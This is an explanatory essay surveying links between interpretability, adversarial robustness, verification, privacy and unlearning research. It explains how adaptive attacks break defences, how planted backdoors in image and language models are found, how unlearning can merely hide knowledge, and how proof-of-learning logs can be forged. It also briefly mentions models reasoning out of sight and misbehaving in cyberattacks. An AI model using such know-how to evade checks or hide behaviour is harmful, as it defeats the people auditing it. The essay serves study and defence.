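Theorems connect private estimates with robust ones, but the proposed links between interpretability, adversarial robustness and verification rest mostly on experiments, some on very small networks. The most hopeful view is that a network people understood would also be hard to fool and easy to prove things about. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) repeat a suggestion that interpretability and robustness could be "two sides of the same coin", then report results that complicate it.

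### Patterns that people cannot see

Much of this discussion goes back to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). Earlier work tended to treat adversarial examples as aberrations, caused by the huge number of possible images or by accidents in the training data. Ilyas and colleagues argued instead that networks respond to real patterns in the data that people don't notice.

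They define a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature is *useful* if that number tends to agree with the correct label, and *robust* if it still does after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to the input.

Suppose a hospital predicts readmission from two measurements, scaled so that zero lies midway between the patients who return and those who don't. The first averages 1 for patients who return and −1 for the rest, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages only 0.2 and −0.2, but it separates the groups better because its standard deviation is 0.1. An attacker who can move a measurement by 0.3 can lower the first measurement's average for returning patients from 1 to 0.7, which weakens the signal but keeps it positive. The same attack lowers the second's average from 0.2 to −0.1, which wrongly suggests that these patients won't return, so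 the second measurement is useful but not robust.

If the measurements are independent and follow bell curves, the most accurate model gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 20. With groups of equal size, it classifies 98.7% of patients correctly, but a change of 0.25 is enough to reverse its prediction for a typical patient. A model that used only the first measurement would withstand any change smaller than 1 for such a patient, but it would be right only 84.1% of the time, so training that rewards accuracy alone favours the more fragile model.

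To show that image networks rely on features like the second measurement, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else was useful:

1. They took a photograph, for example of a dog, from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes.
2. They picked a class at random, say "cat".
3. They searched for a tiny change that made an ordinary trained network classify the dog as a cat.
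4. They labelled the altered photograph "cat" and put it in the new training set.
5. They trained a fresh network on the new set alone and tested it on the original, unaltered test photographs.

Nearly all the labels in the new set look wrong to a person. Yet the fresh network classified 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the two networks scored 87.9% and 96.6%, respectively.

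One objection is that the tiny changes might have carried traces of visible features, such as the shape of a cat's ears. Gabriel Goh measured this leak and found it was small. In a second version of the experiment, which is harder to explain away, Ilyas and colleagues gave every dog the same wrong label, and did likewise for each other class. A network that learned from visible features would have learned to label dogs as, say, cats, and would fail the test. The newly trained network still got 43.7% right.

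They also tried the reverse, filtering the invisible patterns out. For each photograph, they started from an unrelated one and altered it until it produced nearly the same values as the original in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was substantially robust. When they made the images with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Since only the training data differed, this is causal evidence that the data can make a network vulnerable.

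Under this theory, networks trained on similar data would also pick up the same patterns, which could explain why an attack on one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the relabelled images. The kinds that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by attacks designed for the network used to alter the images.

Later work narrowed the theory's scope. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks and that teach a new network nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of parameters. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of visible features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which would make them less strange than the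 relabelling experiment implies. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful non-robust features are, arguing that a network should be able to learn good general representations from truly useful features alone. Ilyas and colleagues had already conceded that other causes might exist. Their experiment shows that many adversarial changes carry information about the classes, but it does not establish how many don't.

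### Readable gradients

If a network relies on patterns that people can't see, an accurate explanation of its predictions has to include those patterns, so people won't understand it. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that making such a network understandable requires changing how it is trained, not just choosing a better explanation method.

Adversarial training seems to be one such change. A common way to explain an image classifier is to draw the gradient, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the score. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues observed that these pictures make more sense to people when the network has been adversarially trained.

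The hospital's two measurements suggest why. The accurate model has a slope of 1 on the first measurement and 20 on the second, but the two groups' averages differ by 2 on the first and only 0.4 on the second. An explanation based on the slopes would therefore give almost all the weight to the second measurement, even though the groups look alike on it. For data of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues proved that adversarial training can improve the worst-case alignment between the slopes and the direction in which the groups differ.

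This link is causal in one direction, because researchers altered the training and the gradients changed. Bereska and colleagues also list studies in the other direction, in which methods meant to make networks more interpretable, such as penalising steep gradients or smoothing attributions, also made them harder to attack. But a penalty on steep gradients limits how fast the output changes with the input, which is close to the definition of robustness, so these methods might work just as well if nobody looked at the explanations.

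An explanation of a network can be easy to read and still be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several kinds of explanation method can give plausible results even for networks with random parameters.

### Superposition as a cause of vulnerability

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposes that when a network stores features in overlapping directions, an attacker can exploit the overlaps. This would explain what happens inside the network during an attack, which the relabelling experiment and the gradients do not.

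Suppose a layer of 80 neurons represents 401 features, and the direction for kidney disease overlaps by 0.1 with each of the other 400. A patient with three other conditions and healthy kidneys then gets a false kidney reading of 0.3. The network can learn to ignore readings below 0.5, which works as long as few features are present at once. An attacker can get past this threshold by raising each of the other 400 features by only 0.025, which adds 400 × 0.025 × 0.1 = 1 to the kidney reading, as much as the disease itself would. If each feature had its own neuron, the overlaps would be zero and the attacker would have to alter the kidney feature directly.

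This proposal would closely connect the two subfields. It implies that adversarial training should reduce superposition, which would explain why robust networks are easier to interpret. It would also explain why they are less accurate, since they would have room for fewer features.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions, using toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature appeared in the data, since networks pack features more densely when each one is rare. Denser packing generally made attacks more damaging, though the damage dipped where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the packing.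 In one comparison, the average overlap between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

Gorton and Lewis could not set the amount of superposition in a real image classifier, ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They could only compare versions with different amounts of adversarial training and measure superposition indirectly. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust versions with less error, and Gorton and Lewis could think of no cause other than reduced superposition. Another possible cause is that a few strong patterns dominate the activity of robust networks, which would make that activity easier to reconstruct regardless of how many weaker features overlapped.

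They also counted the autoencoder's active features. In the last stage of the network, ordinary images activated an average of 126 features, and images altered by projected gradient descent activated 351. This is what one would expect if attacks work by activating many features at once. But a simpler one-step attack activated only 128, so the pattern depends on the attack.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled superposition in larger networks by inserting a narrow layer just before the output. They first tested this on an artificial task in which the network adds up evidence for several classes and picks the one with the most. When the narrow layer had as many neurons as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. When it had a third as many, attacks succeeded, and their directions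 closely matched those calculated from the overlaps, with a similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random directions score about 0.

The same experiment offered an explanation for why attacks transfer. When the data forced separately trained networks to arrange the classes in the same way, 98% of attacks on one network worked on another, compared with 5% when the data allowed different arrangements.

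Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on real photographs. In one example, the change that made a network mistake a truck for a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps predicted. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with two neurons for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, but only 0.16 with ten neurons. The two-neuron version also classified unaltered images poorly, with 58.7% accuracy compared with 89.3% for the ten-neuron version.

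Weight decay, a routine penalty on large parameters, can also create this pressure. When the team removed the narrow layer and increased weight decay, the number of dimensions the network actually used fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

Bereska and colleagues obtained the most awkward result for the simple form of the hypothesis. They needed a measure that works when nobody knows the true features, so they divided a network's activity among the features that a sparse autoencoder finds. If feature i accounts for a share pᵢ of the activity, the number of *effective features* is

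$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

If four features each account for a quarter of the activity, the effective number of features, F, is 4. If one accounts for 70% and the other three for 10% each, F is about 2.6. The degree of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons, so it is 2 for four effective features in two neurons.

They applied adversarial training to networks of various sizes that classified handwritten digits, items of clothing or CIFAR-10 photographs. If the hypothesis were right, F would always fall. It rose when there were only two classes, in some cases to twice its starting value, and fell by up to 60% when there were ten. Among single-layer networks, those with 8 neurons lost features, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. The effect of adversarial training therefore depends on how hard the task is relative to the network's capacity.

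This is compatible with what Gorton and Lewis found, because both of their settings were demanding. Their toy networks had a fifth as many neurons as features, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. A higher feature count also doesn't always mean more interference, since a wide network with spare neurons can add features that don't overlap. Bereska and colleagues do refute the idea that adversarial training always works by removing features. Superposition has been causally linked to vulnerability only in toy networks and in networks with an artificially narrow layer. For ordinary full-sized networks, the evidence comes from indirect measures and correlations.

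### What single-purpose neurons imply

In late 2026 several researchers questioned whether superposition is as common as the hypothesis assumes. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of the "neuron poles" in one language model have a single main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activity and one for negative. Cammarata had helped to find the original examples of superposition in an image network called InceptionV1, and now thinks that superposition was the wrong explanation for them. After ordinary improvements to InceptionV1's design, nearly all the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

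A technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It found that most neurons in another language model have either a single role or one that is by far the most important, though some do mix unrelated concepts. Owen Lewis, a co-author, had argued the year before that superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined what neurons contribute to a model's output. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

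Superposition forces some neurons to respond to several features, so neurons that respond to only one are evidence against superposition in the layers where researchers found them. They also weaken the case that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* stresses that neurons can also respond to several features for other reasons.

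These studies don't refute it, because they mostly describe strong activity on ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step while increasing the model's loss by only 2.9%. A neuron can have one main function and still pass on weak signals about many other things. The attack on the kidney reading works by pushing hundreds of weak signals in the same direction, which ordinary inputs almost never do.

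The result about weak activations also came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 models with the same 2.9% limit. Within the four families of conventional design, larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons for each piece of text as the smallest.

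Some overlap is also unavoidable outside the neurons. As Stevinson and colleagues note, the language model Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 pieces of text using a list of 4,096 numbers. A space with 4,096 dimensions can have at most 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, so some of the directions for different pieces of text must overlap even if every neuron represents only one feature.

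InceptionV1 could help to settle the matter. It is the network that labelled a photograph of a panda a gibbon in the best-known adversarial example. If Cammarata is right that its neurons were never in superposition, either something else caused the mistake or the overlap was elsewhere in the network. Researchers could train the original and improved designs on the same images and attack both. Under the superposition hypothesis, the improved design should be harder to fool if it really has less overlap. This test would change how cleanly a realistic network represents things without using adversarial training, which Gorton and Lewis could not do. However, a new design might affect robustness for other reasons.

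### Shorter proofs from better explanations

The link between interpretability and verification has a firmer logical basis but less evidence. Proving something about a network takes a lot of computation when many cases must be treated separately, and someone who knows how the network works may be able to handle many of them together.

Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on one-layer transformers trained to return the largest number in a list. These are much smaller than the transformers behind language models, and they have attention but no multilayer perceptrons. The researchers wanted to prove a *lower bound* on accuracy, meaning that the network is right on at least a certain share of all possible lists.

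Suppose a simplified version of the task uses lists of four numbers from 1 to 64. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, such lists, and running the network on all of them would prove its exact accuracy. If each list had ten numbers, there would be more than a billion billion lists.

Now suppose someone works out the method the network uses. It gives each number a weight that grows with its size, adds up the weights of repeated numbers, and returns the number with the greatest total. It can go wrong only if several copies of a smaller number outweigh the largest one. A list of four can hold at most three such copies, so the network is always right if each number weighs more than three times as much as the next smaller number, which takes 63 comparisons to check.

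Suppose one comparison fails because 40 weighs only 2.5 times as much as 39. The quickest fix is to count every list whose largest number is 40 as a possible error. There are 40⁴ − 39⁴ = 246,559 such lists, so the proof still guarantees an accuracy of 98.5%. The only lists that actually fail contain one 40 and three 39s, which can occur in four orders. Showing this makes the proof slightly longer but raises the bound to 99.99998%.

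Gross and colleagues proved bounds on the performance of trained networks, using varying amounts of understanding of how the networks work. They found preliminary evidence that more understanding allows shorter proofs, and that the tightness of a bound can measure the quality of the explanation behind it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes a network's parameters and an explanation, and returns a worst-case bound on performance. Because the program proves its bound, a bad explanation can only make the bound weaker, not false. Interpretability has largely lacked tests like this, which don't depend on whether people find an explanation convincing.

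The main obstacle is that simple descriptions of trained networks are only approximately right. Suppose a network deviates from its description in 64 small ways, each of size 0.01 and in a random direction. Together these deviations typically come to about 0.08, but a proof that has no explanation for them must allow for 0.64, the total if they all pointed the same way. Gross and colleagues call such deviations "structureless errors" and found that they compound. They suggest that one solution is to replace worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens, which would give up the certainty that distinguishes verification from testing.

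They also could not shorten much of the part of the proof that covers how the network turns the numbers it attends to into an answer, and their proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into the networks. *Evaluating Explanations* cites two later uses of the method, by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025. Gross and colleagues' experiments show that changing the amount of understanding changes the proof, but only for one toy task. It is unknown whether this would work for a network large enough that a hospital would want it verified.

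Engineers can also shorten proofs without explaining the network, by training for neurons that stay either zero or non-zero, so that a verifier doesn't have to consider both cases. In the toy readmission model, neuron B computes max(0, c − h − 0.1), and for the example patient the sum inside it could lie anywhere from −0.1 to 0.3. If training had produced 0.4 instead of 0.1, that sum could never be positive, so B would always be zero and interval arithmetic would give the exact range of scores in one pass. But that range would be 0.4 to 1.0, so the new model could flag this patient, whom the original provably would not.

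The savings grow quickly with size. Twenty undecided neurons can mean about a million cases, and settling ten of them leaves 1,024. Training for sparse connections also helps, because each neuron then adds up fewer uncertain quantities and the bounds on it are often tighter. Training can't remove every change of state without reducing the network to a linear model. These benefits follow from the mathematics, so they aren't confined to toy networks. But they don't show that understanding a network helps to verify it, because fewer connections and fewer changes of state can simplify the work of both the verifier and the interpretability researcher.

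### Finding planted backdoors

Interpretability could also help with defence directly, by exposing a fault before an attacker uses it. Casper and colleagues (2023) observed in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that interpretability tools had found few bugs that nobody already knew about. They proposed a test in which researchers plant backdoors in a network and see whether the tools help people find them. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can tell whether an interpretation is correct.

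The benchmark has 12 backdoors of three types, triggered by a small patch, a visual style such as that of a painting, or an ordinary object. One was meant to make the network classify pictures containing a fork as cicadas.

Casper and colleagues first tried 16 attribution tools, which mark the parts of an image that most affect the output, and found that the task was difficult for these tools. An attribution tool needs an image to explain, so it can't help an auditor who has no picture of a fork that the network mistakes for a cicada. They therefore also tested seven *feature synthesis* methods, which don't depend on a dataset. These methods construct new images that strongly activate part of the network, such as its output for "cicada", and the images may resemble the trigger.

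Crowdworkers looked at the tools' output and chose the trigger from eight options. With the best method in the 2023 study, they were right 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, so that method did convey information about the backdoors. Most of the tools did clearly worse. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which continued the work, set 49% as the record to beat. A real auditor would have a harder job, because they wouldn't have a list of eight options that included the answer.

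The competition came closer to that situation. Its organisers kept four triggers secret (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant) and invited entrants to find them by any means. They acknowledge that real bugs may not resemble planted backdoors, and regard the benchmark as a basic sanity check. A tool that can't find these triggers is unlikely to find anything subtler, but finding them is weak evidence that it can detect faults nobody planted.

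Practical tests like this have since become more important to interpretability researchers. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems. Another is that researchers need to find out why models have misbehaved, including in cyberattacks on real systems.

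In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap apply this approach to language models with planted backdoors and other hidden behaviours. They compare each neuron with its counterpart from before the extra training, and report that the differences help an auditor find what the training added. The method is more direct than searching for triggers by trial and error, but it requires the earlier version of the model, which a hospital that bought a finished model from an untrusted supplier would not usually have.

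Shone and Dunlap also examined *unlearning*, a defence meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead, some through mechanisms resembling a backdoor, and studying the neurons helped to show how. Here interpretability did help to assess a defence in language models of practical size, but it did not repair the weakness it revealed.

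## Have the subfields repeated one another's testing mistakes?

An unlearning method that only hides knowledge will pass any test that checks for the knowledge in the wrong place. By 2017, tests had misled adversarial robustness researchers in a similar way, and those researchers drew a rule from this about how to test a defence. Researchers working on explanations, privacy, unlearning and verifiable training later had to learn similar rules.

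### Gradient masking

A defence causes *gradient masking* if it leaves an attacker without a useful gradient to follow. The model may be as easy to fool as before, even though the standard attack no longer works.

Suppose the hospital rounds every laboratory value to one decimal place before the toy readmission model sees it. The patient with a creatinine of 0.5 and a haemoglobin of 0.3 scores 0.6 and needs 0.8 for a follow-up visit. Without rounding, the slope for creatinine is 1, so projected gradient descent raises creatinine until it reaches 0.7 and the model flags the patient. With rounding, a change from 0.50 to 0.51 has no effect on the score. The slopes for creatinine and haemoglobin are both zero, so the attack stays where it started, and the hospital could report that its model resists attack.

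A clinic that knew about the rounding would calculate the slopes as if there were no rounding and raise creatinine as before. The model flags the patient as soon as the value passes 0.65, which rounds to 0.7, so the defence makes the attack slightly easier.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this trick against real defences. If a defence contained a step with no usable slope, they ran the step normally but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. When a defence added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. The developers of one randomised defence had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. Averaging reduced that defence's accuracy under attack from 32.8% to zero.

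"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted for 2018 by ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine claimed, without proof, to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The results held up for the other two, which were adversarial training and a variant of it.

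One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training alone. The developers' own results had included a sign that 80% was too high, because adversarial examples made on a different network reduced accuracy to 67%. An attacker who can't see inside the target should do no better than one who can.

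Athalye and colleagues concluded that developers should test every defence with an adaptive attack, and that the attacker should start after the defence is finished and be limited only by the threat model. They acknowledged that much of this advice had already been published. The year before, Carlini and Wagner had published attacks on ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

Most researchers then adopted the rule, at least in name. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet when Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, they substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those the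 developers had tried. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The developers of one defence, k-Winners-Take-All, had designed it to destroy useful gradients, two years after the paper on gradient masking.

Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that illustrated different ideas, so their success against all thirteen does not establish a failure rate for the whole subfield. But they reported on every defence they picked, and the developers of twelve agreed that the attacks worked. The thirteenth group did not reply. The rule therefore became stricter. A defence deserves credit only if it withstands a serious attack designed specifically for it, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate the design of such attacks.

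### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Explanation methods usually face no attacker, but they can also pass a test without working. People often judged saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, by whether they looked sensible. In October 2018, eight months after the paper on gradient masking, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues) examined what the maps look like when a network has learned nothing worth explaining.

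The first test replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. The second trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, although it could only guess on new images. A map that depends on what the network learned should change greatly in both tests. Maps of the plain gradient did, as did those from GradCAM. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM gave almost the same map however much of the network was random. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

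Methods that multiply the gradient by the input gave a mixed result. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are zero, so their product with the gradient is also zero, and the map traces the digit even if the gradient is random. In a photograph of a bird, Adebayo and colleagues could still make out the bird in the map after randomising several blocks of the network. By then the map had almost no correlation with the original when they accounted for whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), a review, lists only two methods as having fully passed.

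In their section on related work, Adebayo and colleagues discuss two earlier attacks on saliency maps but no research on testing defences. They credit the idea of shuffling labels to a study of how networks memorise data. They may still have known what had happened in adversarial robustness, since one of them, Ian Goodfellow, had helped to develop thermometer encoding.

The lesson also differs somewhat. A randomisation test is a control, like the placebo in a drug trial, and statisticians used such tests long before anyone attacked a neural network. Interpretability researchers also had to repeat this lesson to one another. Language researchers had learned it from probes by 2018, and Méloux and colleagues were still making the same point in 2025. Casper and colleagues provided the opposite control by planting backdoors, which are known answers that a good tool should find.

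The tests are still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the parameter test to a new type of image classifier, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) covers both gradient masking and randomisation tests.

### Privacy for the average record

DP-SGD has a proof of privacy but usually reduces accuracy. Researchers have therefore proposed *empirical* privacy defences, which have no proof and must be judged by how well they withstand attacks. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, retested five of these defences. They measured the share of training records that an attacker could identify while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of non-training records.

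Earlier tests calculated the share of people an attacker could identify across the whole dataset. To show why that is misleading, Aerni and colleagues invented a "defence" that reveals whether one particular person is in the data and nothing about anyone else. If a hospital used it to train a model on 10,000 patients' records, the attacker would identify 0.01% of them, and the defence would look almost perfect even though the exposed patient would have no privacy.

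Real data can be nearly as uneven. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 undefended networks, each trained on a random half of the CIFAR-10 photographs. A strong attack identified about 4% of the training images overall, but it succeeded 99.9% of the time on the most exposed image. The exposed images tended to be odd, such as a boat on land or a picture of people labelled "truck".

Testing every defence with 20,000 networks would take too much computation, so the researchers planted 500 unusual images in the data and trained only 64 networks per defence, with each planted image in the training data of half of them. The images had to suit the defence. Wrongly labelled images worked well in most cases, but not for self-supervised learning, which learns mainly from unlabelled images, so there they planted pictures from a different collection.

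Aerni and colleagues also adapted the attack to the defence where necessary. HAMP, one of the five defences, randomises a model's confidence scores but keeps the classes in the same order. This resembles gradient masking, because the scores used by the usual attack now reveal little, even though the model has still memorised its training data. The adapted attack ignores the scores and instead records which of 18 shifted or mirrored copies of an image the model classifies correctly. This almost tripled the share of records identified.

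The table gives the results, including two versions of self-supervised learning:

| Method | Accuracy | Records identified, usual test | Records identified, odd images and suitable attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP (randomises confidence scores) | 88.3% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss (stops the training loss falling too far) | 88.9% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA (learns from models that did not see the record) | 93.1% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
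| Self-supervised learning, SimCLR | 88.2% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised learning, MoCo | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DFKD (trains a second model on synthetic images) | 92.4% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| DP-SGD, tuned for accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| No defence | 94.5% | 13.4% | 100% |

DFKD was the second worst of the five empirical defences, although it looked safest in the usual test. The DP-SGD network leaked far less than any of the five, even though it had so little noise that its proved ε was above 100 million, which guarantees nothing. None of the original evaluations had compared its defence with a DP-SGD network that was more than 80% accurate. But a version of DP-SGD tuned to 91.9% accuracy leaked 63.2% of the planted records.

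All these results come from one dataset, and self-supervised learning was not designed mainly to protect privacy. The comparison is still convincing for HAMP, RelaxLoss and SELENA, which were designed for that purpose.

Aerni and colleagues cite both papers on attacking defences and describe the failure to adapt attacks as a familiar problem from that literature. But they used the standard attack unchanged against RelaxLoss, SELENA and DFKD, so the whole increase in the table for those three defences came from testing records that were more exposed. Work on robustness offered no direct precedent for this, because its evaluators look for the worst change to each image but then average over the images. Privacy researchers could have taken the idea from differential privacy, whose guarantee covers every record.

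In 2021 Choquette-Choo and colleagues had also given privacy researchers a more specific warning, showing that defences which disguise confidence scores fail against attacks that use only the predicted labels. HAMP was published in 2024, three years after this warning. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) had already called for more thorough evaluation, though it emphasised realistic data and uses. The newer criticism seems to have had some effect, and *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) repeats the advice to concentrate on vulnerable records.

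### Unlearning

A patient who withdraws consent may want their record's influence removed from the hospital's model. The hospital could retrain the model without the record, but retraining a large model takes a lot of compute. Most faster unlearning methods give no guarantee, so researchers test them with membership inference. If unlearning has worked, an attacker should be unable to distinguish the model from one trained without the record.

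The usual attack applies one rule to every record, for example that a confidence above 0.9 indicates membership. Suppose any reasonable model gives a typical patient's record a confidence of 0.95. An unusual patient's record gets 0.6 after unlearning and 0.3 from a model that never saw it. This rule flags the typical patient even if they were never in the data, and it misses the unusual one. A separate threshold of 0.45 for the unusual patient would catch the failed unlearning.

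Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues built such an attack in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (March 2024), a month before the study of privacy defences appeared. They trained 256 image networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and made each forget 40 sets of 200 images, one set at a time, which produced 10,240 models. They used half of these models to work out a rule for each image and attacked the other half.

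The usual attack was right less than 55% of the time against the two best unlearning methods, SCRUB and SPARSITY, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attack with separate rules had two to three times as large an advantage over guessing. Both attacks ranked the methods in a similar order, so the weaker one was still somewhat useful for comparing them. Several methods also harmed the privacy of records that nobody had asked to remove. With NegGrad+, the attack improved on nearly 70% of the remaining images tested.

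Hayes and colleagues also trained Google's language model PaLM 2 on invented personal details, false answers and random strings, then tried to make it forget them. For the personal details and false answers, their attack stayed at least about 80% accurate throughout. With one unlearning method, the random strings became harder to identify after two rounds, but further rounds made them easy to identify again because the model now assigned them a lower probability than strings it had not been trained on.

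Hayes and colleagues cite a 2019 guide to evaluating adversarial robustness and recommend that unlearning researchers follow its example by stating a threat model. They also warn against adopting their own attack without thought, because it assumes that a record's scores follow a bell curve. In an artificial case where the scores did not, the attack was only about 58% accurate, and dropping the assumption raised its accuracy to nearly 80%.

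### Forged records of training

*Proof-of-learning* is a form of verifiable computation meant to show that someone trained a model, for instance when two companies both claim to own it. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, March 2021) introduced the method. The trainer saves the parameters at intervals, along with a list of the records used in between, and a verifier repeats some of the training steps instead of checking a cryptographic proof.

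Two computers can give slightly different results for the same step, so the verifier has to allow some error. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) writes the condition for a valid log as

$$d\left(\theta_{i+1},\ g(\theta_i, x_i)\right) \le \epsilon$$

Here θᵢ is one saved set of parameters, xᵢ is the data used next, g is the training step, and d measures the distance between the result and the next saved set. The tolerance ε is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy.

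Jia and colleagues considered four ways to forge a log. They argued that working backwards from a stolen model would take at least as much computation as training it. In August 2021, Zhang, Liu and colleagues described a way that took less computation in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. They changed a training record until the training step gave the parameters they wanted, much as an adversarial example is made by changing an input until the model gives a chosen output.

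Suppose a model with one parameter predicts w times x, its loss is half the squared error, and each training step subtracts 0.1 times the gradient from w. A thief has stolen a model with w = 3 and wants to pretend that training moved it there from w = 2. The thief takes a record whose outcome is 9 and adjusts its x to 2. The prediction is then 4, which is 5 too low, so the gradient is −5 × 2 = −10 and the step moves w from 2 to exactly 3. A verifier who repeats this step will find nothing wrong, although the thief never trained the model.

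Zhang and colleagues showed, with theory and experiments, that they could forge valid logs with much less work than it takes to make honest ones. A second critique, *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), followed a year later. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed a version of proof-of-learning that resists attackers as an open problem.

By 2026 at least one group was making more modest claims for this kind of scheme. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, accept that forgers can produce proof-of-learning logs cheaply. In their scheme, the trainer states the dataset and procedure in advance and commits to the saved parameters before finding out which segments of the run the verifier will repeat. If the trainer fabricated a share s of the segments, k random checks catch at least one with a probability of at least

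$$1-(1-s)^k$$

If a trainer fabricated a fifth of the segments, ten checks would catch the fabrication at least 89% of the time, but a trainer who fabricated only 1% would escape them about 90% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect cheating from gradient statistics, without repeating any training steps. This caught some kinds of tampering, but none of their detectors could distinguish honest runs from fabricated ones that copied genuine statistics. They tested the scheme only on networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, and verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining. They offer no cryptographic guarantee.

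### Division, incentives or difficulty

These failures might have had little to do with the division. Developers who break their own defence may have nothing to publish, while a weak attack makes the defence look impressive. The task is also lopsided because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, one successful attack is enough to defeat a defence, but its developers have to show that none can succeed. Developers of language model safeguards face the same problem, because people who want to misuse a model can adapt to its safeguards.

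Researchers repeated the mistake within their own subfields, as they would if incentives were the main cause. The division between subfields cannot explain these cases. Robustness researchers published broken defences in 2018 and 2020 after clear warnings from their own colleagues, and privacy researchers disguised confidence scores again after the 2021 warning.

Incentives are only part of the explanation. Jamie Hayes and Eleni Triantafillou, who helped expose the weakness of SCRUB, had helped develop it the year before. The acknowledgments in the second critique of proof-of-learning include members of the lab that hosts the original scheme's code, so the critique probably came from people close to the original team. That team had also taken forgery seriously but missed a way to do it. Good attacks are hard to invent, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier papers made this harder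 by presenting only the attack that finally worked, without explaining how the attackers found it.

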